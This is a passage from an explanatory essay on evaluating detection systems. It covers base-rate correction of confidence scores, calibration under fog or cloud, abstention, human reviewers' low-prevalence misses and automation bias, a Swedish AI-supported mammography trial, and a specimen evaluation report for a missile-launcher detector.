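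If the average score was 90 percent and only 25 percent of answers were correct, the ECE was at least 0.65. In terms of odds, the program's confidence was 9 to 1 in favour when the actual odds were 3 to 1 against, a 27-fold error. A change in the base rate alone could produce an error that large, and simple arithmetic would correct it. In this test, the new sensor and angle are more likely to be the cause, in which case that correction wouldn't work.

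### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Developers often train a detector on roughly equal numbers of targets and non-targets so that it doesn't ignore the rare class, but this distorts its confidence scores. *Calibrate* (2022), a paper on software for inspecting model outputs, found that balancing the classes left predictions of the rare class severely overconfident.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. A calibrated score combines how common targets were in the training data with how much more often an item like this one is a target than a non-target:

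odds from the score = base-rate odds in training × strength of the evidence in the item

If targets and non-targets look the same in use as they did in training, the strength of the evidence stays the same and only the base-rate odds change. So:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in training)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is a target. With equal numbers of targets and non-targets in training, the base-rate odds were 1 to 1. If one item in 1,000 is a target when the detector is in use, the base-rate odds are 1 to 999, and the corrected odds are 9 to 999. That is a probability of 9 / 1,008, or about 0.9 percent.

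| Score learned on equal numbers | 1 target in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The correction never changes the order of the candidates, so it finds no extra targets. It tells the analyst what the scores are worth.

The last few decimal places of a confidence score can matter a lot. When one item in 1,000 is a target, a score of 0.999 can mean an even chance that the item is real, while 0.9999 can mean a chance of about 91%. Few tests are large enough to show whether a detector's scores are that accurate. By the rule of three, showing that at most one in 10,000 top-scoring items is harmless takes about 30,000 such items without an error. The missile-site network of 2017 gave one real site a score of 0.99999, but it had only 94 sites to learn from, too few for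 anyone to check what that score meant.

### When nobody knows the base rate

The correction requires the base rate where the detector is used, which an agency searching a new region rarely knows. Under the right conditions, the agency can estimate that rate from the new images without labelling any of them.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a widely used method in 2002, and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out its steps. The method takes the training base rate as its first estimate, corrects every score for that estimate, and averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing.

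Another approach, which Lipton, Wang and Smola studied in 2018, needs only the detector's decisions. The share of items that raise an alarm is a mixture of true and false alarms, so a little algebra gives:

base rate = (share of items raising an alarm − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This estimate of the base rate is unreliable when targets are rare. For example, if a detector with a recall of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent raises alarms on 1.1 percent of items, the formula gives a base rate of about 1 in 1,000. But if the false-positive rate in the new region is 0.9 percent, the base rate is about 2 in 1,000, and if it is 1.1 percent, the base rate is zero. Almost all the alarms are false, so a small error in the false-positive rate causes a large error in the estimate.

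Both methods assume that only the base rate has changed. The method of Saerens and colleagues also needs well-calibrated initial scores, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the detector has to be reasonably accurate, a condition that later work rarely mentions.

A change in appearance can make the corrected scores worse than the raw ones. When haze or camouflage lowers the scores of real launchers, the average score falls, which lowers the method's estimate of the base rate and reduces every score further. Convincing decoys raise the estimated base rate and with it the score of every other candidate. An opponent who can alter the detector's input can therefore influence the correction. It is safer to estimate the base rate from another source, such as an audit or past searches, even if that estimate is only accurate to within a factor of ten.

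### Newer models on unfamiliar images

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image classifiers were underconfident on ordinary photographs, although researchers had long described neural networks as overconfident, especially on unfamiliar images. As the team added noise, blur or fog to the pictures, accuracy fell but the ECE improved, because the usual drift towards overconfidence cancelled the initial underconfidence. That improvement looks more like luck than the result of confidence scores that track accuracy. When the team adapted newer models to photographs of skin lesions, the ECE worsened as image quality fell.

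*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite-image tasks such as classifying land use. Half the models were trained on satellite or aerial images and half on ordinary photographs. On clean images they averaged 84 percent accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04. When artificial cloud was added at the middle of five levels, accuracy fell to 34 percent, and the ECE rose to 0.40 for the models trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.24 for the others. A model's calibration on clean images barely predicted its calibration under cloud.

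The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw outputs by a single number before they are converted to probabilities. Developers choose that number using labelled images, which are normally clean. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut one model's ECE on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised another model's ECE under the heaviest corruption. For the models trained on satellite or aerial images, it left the ECE under cloud at 0.40. A more complex method roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

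The clouds were synthetic, and the team trained only a simple final layer on top of each model, so fully retrained models might do better. But few developers seem to measure calibration. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers that introduce models for satellite imagery and found that none reported it.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, can also output their confidence as text. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and tested whether five small models could choose the correct name for an object in a red box from four options. When visibility fell to two metres, every model's accuracy was close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Four of the models still had an average internal confidence of 0.68 to 0.84, and for one of those four, Gemma 4 E2B, the confidence given in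 text averaged 100 percent.

The paper's yes-or-no test, in which models judged whether a boxed object was, for example, a car, is closer to what a detector does. In the thickest fog, three models whose results the paper breaks down answered "no" almost every time, even when the right answer was "yes", with an average internal confidence of 0.92 or more. A surveillance system that behaved this way would miss almost every target in thick fog and still assign high confidence to its "no" answers.

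Increasing a model's size alone doesn't seem to eliminate overconfidence. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) found that it persisted in models with up to 38 billion parameters. In *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026), the most accurate of six models on brain scans was also the most confident when wrong, with an average confidence of 97 percent.

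The leading commercial models have become less overconfident. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 models could tell real portraits from AI-generated ones. Among models available in June 2026, average confidence exceeded accuracy by up to 29 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had a difference of 0.1 points and a balanced accuracy of 92.8 percent.

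But Kim and colleagues gave real and AI-generated portraits equal weight, so the agreement holds only at that base rate. Claude Fable 5, another July model, was slightly underconfident on average. It caught all 132 AI portraits but also flagged 15 of the 66 real ones. If one portrait in 100 were AI-generated, only about 4 percent of the portraits it flagged would be AI-generated. The portraits were also clear and well lit, so the test doesn't show how these models' confidence would change with fog or a new sensor.

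### Abstaining on doubtful cases

Besides raising an alarm or staying silent, a detector can abstain and pass the item to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on weighing the penalty for an error against the penalty for declining to answer.

With calibrated scores, the losses from checks and errors determine when the detector should abstain. Suppose a human check carries a loss of 1 unit, acting on a false alarm 20 and missing a target 100. Staying silent has a lower expected loss than a check only if the chance of a target is below 1 percent, and an immediate alarm does only if the chance is above 95 percent. Cases in between should go to a person. If the scores are overconfident, as in the Air Force test, many doubtful cases will skip the check.

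*Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a medical model that gave 76 wrong recommendations per 100 patients on a very hard set of questions. After training to make its stated confidence match its accuracy, and with low-confidence answers withheld, that number fell to 25. On an easier set, the model made recommendations for about 74 patients in 100 and was right for 71 of them, but the other 26 got no recommendation.

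Stricter error limits require a model to abstain more often. In *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), a model judged claims about which objects were in a picture. It had to abstain on 82 percent of all claims to keep errors to 5 percent of the claims it asserted, and on 60 percent to keep errors to 20 percent.

Models also tend not to abstain unless prompted to. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 models on pairs of simulated videos. In one video of each pair the outcome was visible, and in the other a wall hid it or the clip ended too early. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 30 percent of the unanswerable questions. When instructed to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it abstained on 83 percent, but its abstentions on answerable questions also rose, from 1.5 to 4.2 percent. Exact wording can matter too. In moderately thick fog, one of Fauzan and Surya's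 models chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" 85 percent of the time, but a plain "I don't know" only 53 percent. On the yes-or-no questions, the four more confident models hardly ever abstained, even with the clearer wording.

Over a million tiles, nearly all of them harmless, a needless abstention rate of 4.2 percent would send about 42,000 to analysts, or 38 hours of work at 3.3 seconds each.

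Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low helps least where abstention would be most useful. Lehmann and colleagues dropped the 10 percent of answers with the lowest confidence. This improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to nothing as the corruption grew heavier, because so many of the wrong answers had high confidence. They suggest checking inside the model for signs of unfamiliar input instead, but have not tested whether that would restore calibration.

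A simpler option is to have the detector abstain based on conditions that can be measured without it, such as cloud cover, visibility or the sensor's angle. Such a rule would have sent the Air Force's near-vertical images to an analyst regardless of the program's confidence score. It would not help with a good decoy on a clear day, when the sensor, angle and weather are familiar.

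## People and second systems that check the alarms

A detector with low precision can still be useful if a person or a second system checks each alarm before anyone acts on it. The checker may be a more expensive machine, an analyst at a screen or a guard who opens the flagged box. How much a check helps depends on whether it catches the detector's mistakes or repeats them, and people who check alarms make mistakes of their own.

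### A second screener for the cargo

Cazares sends the 590 boxes that set off the cargo screener through a slower, more expensive machine. The second machine raises an alarm on 88 of the 90 threats among them and on 20 of the 500 harmless boxes.

| Screening | Boxes examined | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screener | 10,100 | 90 | 500 | 15% | 90% |
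| Second screener, after the first | 590 | 88 | 20 | 81% | 88% |

The second machine is better than the first, but most of the gain in precision comes from the higher share of threats among the boxes it receives. The first screener removes most of the harmless boxes, which raises the base rate from 1 percent to 15 percent. If the second machine screened all 10,100 boxes alone at the same error rates, it would find about 98 threats and raise 400 false alarms, a precision of 20 percent.

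The second machine can't catch the ten threats the first one missed, because those boxes are already on the aircraft. So the recall of the whole chain cannot exceed 90 percent, however good the second check is.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

Cazares simply specifies how the second machine performs on the 590 flagged boxes. A programme manager is more likely to have a false-positive rate from a test on ordinary cargo, and would have to assume that the same rate holds for boxes that another machine has already wrongly flagged. That assumption may be wrong, because a dense block of cheese, for example, might look like an explosive to any X-ray machine.

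Suppose some of the 500 false alarms come from harmless contents that both machines always flag, and the second machine wrongly flags 4 percent of the rest.

| Share of false alarms that fool both machines | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 81% |
| 10% | 68 | 56% |
| 50% | 260 | 25% |
| All | 500 | 15% |

Even a 10 percent overlap more than triples the number of false alarms that remain. If the overlap is complete, the second machine removes no false alarms and still misses two threats.

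Shared misses matter more if the airport uses the second machine to look for threats that the first one missed. The second machine would then also have to screen the 9,510 boxes that didn't set off an alarm. If the two machines' errors are unrelated, it would probably find all ten missed threats, but it would also raise about 380 more false alarms. If all ten contain an explosive that neither machine can detect, it would raise those false alarms without finding any of the threats.

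A tester can measure the overlap by running both machines on the same labelled boxes. If their errors are unrelated, both machines should wrongly flag about 0.2 percent of the harmless boxes (0.05 × 0.04), or 20 in 10,000. If both wrongly flagged 260, the second check would be much weaker than it appeared when tested alone.

A check is most likely to avoid the detector's errors if it uses different evidence. Opening a box provides such evidence. Searching sharper images of possible missile sites for launch pads and vehicles also did, though to a lesser degree. An analyst who looks at the same hazy image the detector used may well make the same mistake.

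### People miss more targets when targets are rare

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search artificial baggage images and varied how often a target appeared. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, report that the error rate was 7 percent when half the images contained a target, 16 percent when a tenth did and 30 percent when one in 100 did. Nearly all the errors were misses.

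Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were slips of the hand. Volunteers who had answered "no target" dozens of times in a row pressed the same key again too quickly, and when the researchers let them correct their last answer, they often did. That is a fair criticism of the baggage experiment, but a radiologist writing a report has more time to notice a slip.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital practice's normal workload over nine months. During that time, about 1 percent of the practice's cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing that it was a study, and missed an average of 12 percent of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers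 that the practice had missed.

The two readings differed in setting as well as base rate, since one was clinical work and the other an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. The 30 percent figure is not an estimate of the practice's usual miss rate, because some of the inserted mammograms came from women whose cancer an earlier reader had overlooked.

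When targets are rare, people seem to need more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found this shift, but no reliable change in observers' ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller than the average.

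A higher threshold is partly reasonable, because an ambiguous shadow is less likely to be a tumour when tumours are rare. It becomes a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because the reader's threshold reflects how common the target is and not the harm a miss would do.

The effect is strongest for kinds of target that almost never appear. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches. The searches were by game players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An analyst who often sees one type of launcher could therefore overlook a new type.

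A detector can reduce this problem by raising the base rate for the person who checks its alarms. If Wolfe's error rates applied to the cargo, a person searching images of all the boxes would find about 70 of the 100 threats. A person checking only the 590 alarms, of which 15 percent are real, would find at least 76, even though the detector had already missed ten. The comparison is rough because Wolfe's error rates come from laboratory volunteers, not cargo inspectors. It also shows that a more precise detector could help the person checking its alarms miss fewer targets.

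Adding a second person may not improve detection of rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which two people searched together and did not find more of them. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, raised detection. The bursts also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would.

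### Alarms that people ignore or switch off

People may also stop responding to a detector that is usually wrong. Cazares collects three incidents in which somebody had silenced a warning:

- In 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked a warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. Someone had turned off the audible radar alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him, and the operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared.
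- The same year an Amtrak train collided near Baltimore, killing 15 people. Investigators found tape around the alarm whistle in the cab.
- In 2006 controllers at Los Angeles airport turned off a sound alert after a false alarm. Two days later, a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet.

These cases show that silencing an alarm can have terrible consequences, but not how often people silence alarms or how low precision has to fall before they do. Only the Los Angeles account clearly gives a false alarm as the reason. The train crews disliked the sound of the whistle, which would have been just as annoying if every warning had been correct.

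Kraus writes that special operators in Somalia disconnected the early, error-prone version of Maven because they found it useless. They later found it helpful for some tasks, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

Laboratory work suggests a more gradual response than switching the system off. Cazares cites a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton on "probability matching", in which people respond to alarms about as often as they expect alarms to be real. If the cargo screener's staff knew that 15 percent of alarms were real and opened 15 percent of the flagged boxes at random, they would open about 89 boxes and find about 14 threats. The screener's recall is 90 percent, but the recall of screener and staff together would be only 14 percent.

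So low precision can reduce recall in use, even though the two are measured separately in a test. Staff should open all 590 boxes, because missing a bomb is much worse than making a needless check, but they may stop after opening hundreds of harmless ones.

### Deferring to the system

People also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, of accepting a system's answer when they have good reason to reject it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied this in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

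People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 19 percent among those least familiar with AI, 29 percent among the moderately familiar and 22 percent among the most familiar. Moderate familiarity may therefore make people more willing to follow AI. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so a changed answer could be a correction or a mistake.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They report that cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages are of all trials, including those where the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates that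 8.3 percent of cadets' answers and 18.2 percent of the public's followed it.

The cadets had been taught about AI, which may explain the difference. They were also much better at recognising the aircraft, with 77 percent correct in practice rounds against 52 percent for the public. Members of the public were therefore close to guessing and had little reason to reject advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but other differences between cadets and civilians, or between 2022, when the public took part, and 2025, could also explain the result.

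Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is harder to trust because it seems to include many people who had the right answer from the start. It counts anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice, and the number of trials almost exactly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice.

Doctors also defer to automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers,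 the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

The experimenters invented the suggestions and made an unusually large share of them wrong, so the size of the drop may be different in a hospital. Newer studies found smaller drops. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right next step for 84.0 percent of breast-imaging cases when the AI's estimate was right and 67.3 percent when it was wrong.

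*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that readers of X-rays improved by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and got worse by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice helps on average as long as the AI is right in more than 26 percent of cases. Students gained 13.0 points when it was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, so for them it has to be right in more than 42 percent of cases. A detector of rare targets may be right often enough over all items but not on its alarms alone, since only 15 percent of the cargo screener's alarms are real.

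Deference to the computer can cause misses as well as false alarms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites evidence that wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had identified without help. This is another case of shared error, but here the computer's answer causes the reader's mistake.

### Calibrated trust

People reject real alarms because targets are rare and false alarms are frequent, and they accept false alarms because they defer to the system. Both kinds of error have killed people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and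 Kahn note that established practice had favoured the automated settings.

Telling operators to trust a system more, or less, therefore fixes one problem by worsening the other. Here are four invented ways of reviewing the cargo screener's 590 alarms:

| Reviewer | Real alarms accepted | False alarms accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 of 90 | 50 of 500 | 62% | 81% |
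| Told to trust the screener more | 86 of 90 | 200 of 500 | 30% | 86% |
| Told to trust it less | 54 of 90 | 10 of 500 | 84% | 54% |
| Given a sharper image of each box | 86 of 90 | 10 of 500 | 90% | 86% |

General advice about how much to trust the detector only changes the reviewer's threshold for accepting an alarm. A sharper image improves both precision and recall because it helps the reviewer tell real alarms from false ones.

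Calibrated trust means relying on a system in each case as much as its performance in that case warrants. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues describe a common rule that people should accept about 80 percent of the suggestions from a system that is right 80 percent of the time. They object that people also need to know which suggestions to accept. The staff who opened a random 15 percent of the flagged boxes followed the common rule exactly but left 76 of the 90 detected threats unopened.

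Alarms and non-alarms from the same system can also call for very different responses. When the cargo screener doesn't flag a box, it is right 99.9 percent of the time, but only 15 percent of its alarms are correct. Staff could sensibly load an unflagged box without opening it, but it would be foolish to accuse the sender of a flagged box before looking inside.

Mikhaylova and colleagues see much over-reliance as a form of the base-rate fallacy. They propose that users first estimate the chance of a target themselves, then see the system's answer and a calculation that combines it with their estimate. When they wrote, Mikhaylova and colleagues had built a prototype but had not yet tested whether it helps.

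The evidence is better for the simpler step of forming a judgment before seeing the computer's. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports that readers over-rely on computer marks more when the marks appear with the image than when they appear after the reader's first decision. Mikhaylova and colleagues warn that judging first can lead people to rely on the system too little. It is also impractical for a search over 90,000 square kilometres, where the detector is used because nobody has time to look first. Analysts could still judge each flagged image before seeing the detector's confidence score.

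### How long a review takes

A human check is worth little if the person has no time to disagree. In her book on Maven, Manson quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus cites the passage as a sign of how small the human role in targeting can become.

Speed alone doesn't prove that the officer was careless. The novices in the missile-site search took 1.2 seconds per candidate, and 95 percent of the places they accepted were real. But they rejected nearly everything they saw, and a ring of launch pads is easy to recognise. A long run of acceptances would be alarming if most of an operator's detections are false, but it could be correct if the detector has become very precise. Manson doesn't report how many detections the officer rejected or how many of the accepted ones were real.

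The time available for each review is easy to calculate:

time per alarm = number of reviewers × working time of each / number of alarms

The 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine on its record day. If half of Maven's detections that day had been false, and reviewers had removed all the false ones, they would have had to check 534 detections. One person working eight hours would have had 54 seconds for each. At five minutes each, the job would have taken more than 44 hours, or six people working eight-hour shifts.

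The numbers were larger in the 2026 war with Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take about 57 hours of work a day, a small burden for a large military staff. So a shortage of people does not by itself force officers to approve targets in seconds, though a commander who wants each strike within minutes might.

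How much time a reviewer needs depends on the question. A reviewer may see at a glance that a hillside set off an alarm. Deciding whether a building is still in military use may require recent images, other intelligence and a colleague's opinion, and more time with the original image won't settle it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias seems to vary with the task, so a time limit that is safe for one kind of review may not be safe for another.

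An agency could find out how much time reviewers need for each detection by giving them a mixture of known real and false detections, at a realistic base rate, and varying the time allowed. If reviewers wrongly accept 40 percent of the false detections after five seconds, 10 percent after a minute and 9 percent after five minutes, a minute is about right, and reviewers would need better evidence to improve much further. The agency could then plant a few known false detections in daily work to check whether reviewers still reject them when tired or in a hurry.

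The design of the screen can also affect how often people reject false alarms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If an officer can accept a detection with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, extra review time may not produce many more rejections.

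### The Swedish breast-screening trial

All these effects operate together when people use a detector, so the most informative test is of the people and the system together, at the real base rate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of such a test, the Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

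A hospital learns quickly about false alarms, because further tests show that a woman called back has no cancer. It learns nothing at once about a cancer that the radiologists missed, since the woman goes home with a normal result. The researchers therefore had to wait for "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Recall is then:

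recall = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rise in recall was statistically significant, and the share of healthy women called back did not increase. These figures and the trial's counts of cancers found at screening imply that about 30 percent of the women called back in the AI group had cancer, compared with 25 percent in the other group, so most alarms were still false.

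There were 12 percent fewer interval cancers with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. Even in such a large trial, the rates imply only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and the result just meets that standard.

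Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Some of the additional cancers might have stayed unnoticed until the next screening round or later, and some might never have caused harm. Finding any of them raises recall as the formula defines it, even if it prevents no interval cancer. Recall also rose for invasive cancers, which makes it less likely that the AI mainly helped radiologists find harmless ones. A longer follow-up could show whether the additional detections lead to fewer advanced cancers.

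The trial is strong evidence that this combination of software, radiologists and working rules finds more cancers without more false alarms. It doesn't show how often the radiologists deferred to a wrong suggestion or rejected a correct one, because it measured only the combined result of radiologists and software. A hospital that let the software dismiss mammograms without a human reader would be using a different system and would need to count the missed cancers again.

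## What an evaluation should tell a decision-maker

A hospital manager can use the Swedish trial's results directly, but someone deciding whether to buy or rely on another detector may get only an accuracy figure. A useful evaluation needs ten items, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

| What testers should report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The task and the unit counted | taking a score for sorting pictures as a score for searching land |
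| The threshold | pairing the recall of a lenient setting with the false alarms of a strict one |
| Recall | forgetting the misses, which operators rarely see |
| False alarms per day, hour or square kilometre | assigning too few people to check alarms |
| Expected precision at several base rates | assuming that most alarms will be real |
| Confidence intervals | treating a lucky result in a small test as certain |
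| Conditions tested and not tested | relying on a clear-weather figure in snow |
| Results against decoys and camouflage | assuming that an opponent will not react |
| The review process | expecting people to catch errors without the time or evidence to do so |
| An expiry date | using old figures after the detector or its surroundings have changed |

An evaluation should first state the task, because tasks that use similar technology can differ greatly in difficulty. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, the US satellite-imagery agency, told The Cipher Brief that a face fills about 80 percent of the camera's view at an airport passport gate. An object his agency looks for fills about 0.02 percent of a satellite image. A high score at the gate is therefore no evidence that a satellite search will work.

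An evaluation should report how many false alarms staff would have to handle each day. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes Omnilert's gun-detection software, which Baltimore County's schools connected to more than 7,000 security cameras. If each camera raised one false alarm a year, staff would have to handle about 19 a day.

An incident at the same schools shows why the report should cover the review process. In October 2025 the software allegedly mistook a pupil's bag of Doritos for a gun. Four teenagers say in a lawsuit, filed in November 2026, that police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed them after the alert had been cancelled. If their account is right, a reviewer caught the false alarm and the harm happened anyway. Testers who counted only the alarms that survived review would record this case as a success. They should also report who can cancel an alarm, how long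 that takes and how responders find out.

Shaya recommends that anyone who publishes an accuracy figure for radar recognition also report the gap between the training and test angles, and the scores of one network that sees only the background and another that sees only the vehicle. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a guide to military decision software, advises testers to try a system under different operating conditions and tell users where it does well and badly. It warns that operators cannot always tell when performance has dropped.

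Even a thorough evaluation goes out of date. Probasco and colleagues give the example of models that successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains until the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020. A report can expire on a fixed date, or earlier if a stated event occurs, such as a software update or a new sensor.

### A specimen report

Here is a one-page report on an invented detector that searches 50,000 square kilometres of satellite images a day for missile launchers. The area contains ten launchers.

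| Item | Launcher detector, version 3 |
|---|---|
| Task | flag possible launchers for an analyst to check |
| Unit | one day's search; neighbouring detections count as one alarm |
| Threshold | 0.8 in every test |
| Tests | 20 clear days, 5 snowy days and 4 clear days against a red team, on different land each day |
| Not tested | forest, haze, radar images, launcher types that appeared after training |
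| Review | one analyst spends a minute on each alarm, using a sharper image |
| Do not use | to declare land empty, or to act on an alarm without review |
| Valid until | 30 June 2027, or until the software, sensor or launcher types change |

| Average per day | Clear | Snow | Clear, with nets and decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 95 percent interval, per 10 launchers | 7.4 to 8.5 | 2.6 to 5.5 | 3.4 to 6.6 |
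| False alarms | 100 | 300 | 130 |
| Lowest and highest day | 60 and 170 | 180 and 450 | 110 and 160 |
| Alarms that are real | 8 of 108 (7%) | 4 of 304 (1%) | 5 of 135 (4%) |
| The same, if the area held 1 launcher | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| The same, if it held 100 | 44% | 12% | 28% |
| Real launchers among alarms the analyst accepts | 7 of 12 | 3 of 18 | 4 of 14 |
| Review time | 1.8 hours | 5.1 hours | 2.3 hours |

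The intervals treat the launchers as independent. The data include only five snowy days, and if launchers on the same day tend to be found or missed together, the snow interval should be wider.

A brochure might describe the same detector as "95 percent accurate". A reader could take this to mean that 95 alarms in 100 are real or that the detector finds 95 launchers in 100. In clear weather, 7 alarms in 100 are real and the detector finds 80 launchers in 100. In snow, those figures fall to 1 and 40.

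The 95 percent could still be a correct result from some test. If the test used equal numbers of pictures with and without launchers, the developer must have used easier pictures or a lower threshold than in the search, because a detector with a recall of 80 percent can't score above 90 percent on such a test, even if it raises no false alarms. If the developer instead divided the land into tiles of one square kilometre and counted them all, accuracy would fall only from about 99.8 percent in clear weather to 99.4 percent in snow, even though recall halves and false alarms triple. A detector that never raised an alarm would score higher, at 99.98 percent.

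The claim that a detector is "95 percent accurate" can be true but unhelpful, like the oracle's answer in the story from which Probasco and colleagues take their title. King Croesus asked the oracle whether to attack Persia, and it replied that he would destroy a great empire, which turned out to be his own.

A commander can use the specimen to plan. On a clear day, one analyst needs less than two hours to review the alarms and confirms seven of the ten launchers. On a snowy day, the analyst needs five hours and confirms only three, and the detector raises no alarm for six. The commander might keep using the detector in snow but also have analysts search the most likely hiding places by eye.

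### Counts and percentages

The specimen gives "8 of 108" as well as 7 percent because many people reason better with counts. Psychologists use the term "natural frequencies" for whole-number counts that show how each part relates to the whole.

*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer with 24 experienced physicians. The physicians were told that 0.3 percent of people have colon cancer and that a screening test for it has a recall of 50 percent and a false-positive rate of 3 percent. They were then asked how likely a patient with a positive result is to have cancer. Their answers ranged from 1 to 99 percent, while the correct answer is about 5 percent.

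Of every 10,000 people, 30 have this cancer, and 15 of them test positive. About 300 of the 9,970 people who don't have it also test positive, so about 15 of 315 positive results are real. When Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave another 24 physicians the information as counts like these, called natural frequencies, 16 found the right answer. With so few physicians, the true share who would find it could be anywhere from about 45 to 84 percent.

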